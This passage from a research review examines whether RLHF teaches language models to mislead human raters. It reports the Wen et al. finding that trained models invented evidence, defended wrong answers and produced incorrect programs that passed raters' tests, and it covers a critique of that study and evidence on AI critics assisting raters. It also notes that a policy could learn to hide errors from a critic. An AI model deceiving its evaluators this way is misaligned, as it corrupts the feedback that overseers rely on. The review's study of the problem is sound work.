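The trained story models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Incorrect programs became harder to read, and some passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

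In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness. These models became more accurate and misled raters far less often when they were wrong. This result indirectly supports assisting raters with critiques. If the critiques make labels more accurate, the policy earns less reward for answers that only look correct.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs in the training set-up caused much of the effect. The code gave the policy only the opening of each story and gave the reward model none of it. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that about 86–88% did not contain enough information to answer the question. A policy trained this way can learn to sound correct even though it can seldom learn to answer correctly.

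They reran the experiment with general human preferences, one of the original three. They restored the full stories, switched to a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model had finished near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though it no longer gained reward while losing accuracy.

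In Chandna and colleagues' last test, the original pattern was absent even with the text missing, so the newer model or the change in prompting must also have mattered. This test doesn't support their conclusion that the missing text entirely explains the pattern in this setting. In the programming experiment, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, says its authors would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

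In that version, Wen and colleagues reply that many companies also train on shortened text. They also say they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate raters who lack the time to check long documents. The first point may be true of some developers, but a set-up in which most questions are unanswerable is still a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. The second is less persuasive because the raters in their own study were given the stories.

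Nobody has repeated the human part of the study, so its finding that people approved more of the wrong answers from these trained models still stands. The dispute is over whether normal training would produce such models, and how strong the effect would be. Both sides accept that rewarding a policy for human approval can give it an incentive to mislead.

If the effect is real, a critic becomes more valuable after the policy is trained. By the figures in the table's first row, a critic that helped raters catch half of the wrong story answers they had been approving would bring a gain of about 20 points before training and 33 after. If the critic also raised wrongful rejections by 6 points, the break-even share would fall from about 23% before training to 16% after. But neither side gave raters a critic, and if they had, the policy would have learned different ways of getting wrong answers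 approved.

### What other human–AI experiments suggest

A wider set of experiments shows that assistance usually helps people, though often less than it could. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each difference in performance in standard deviations to compare different tasks.

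| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues cite two results from one earlier study that illustrate the last two rows. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews (55% against 73%), and people and the AI together reached 69%. In classifying birds, where people were better than the AI (81% against 73%), the two together reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

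The first row supports a developer's decision to give raters a critic, and the last row supports removing the raters once the critic is better than they are. But the experiments measured accuracy on a fixed set of tasks. If the critic supplied the labels alone, the policy would only have to satisfy the critic, and training could teach it to hide errors from the critic. A rater who checks claims independently could still catch those errors.

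The averages also may not apply to AI critics, because results varied widely between experiments, most experiments involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and all of them predate today's models. Neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly affected how well the combinations performed.

Developers can make assistance more likely to help by choosing which answers people judge. Jain and colleagues used people's ratings only for the low-confidence sentences, where people beat the model. Vaccaro and colleagues found a benefit under the same condition. Developers can also apply the break-even formula separately to each type of answer, since a critic that worsens judgements on easy questions may still improve them on hard ones, where more answers are flawed.

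Raters may also need to find out when the critic was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants saw AI explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the range of uncertainty around that estimate includes no benefit.

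None of the experiments varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Still, telling raters how they did could plausibly make written critiques more useful to them than explanations have been to most participants. Planting errors is an easy way to provide this feedback.
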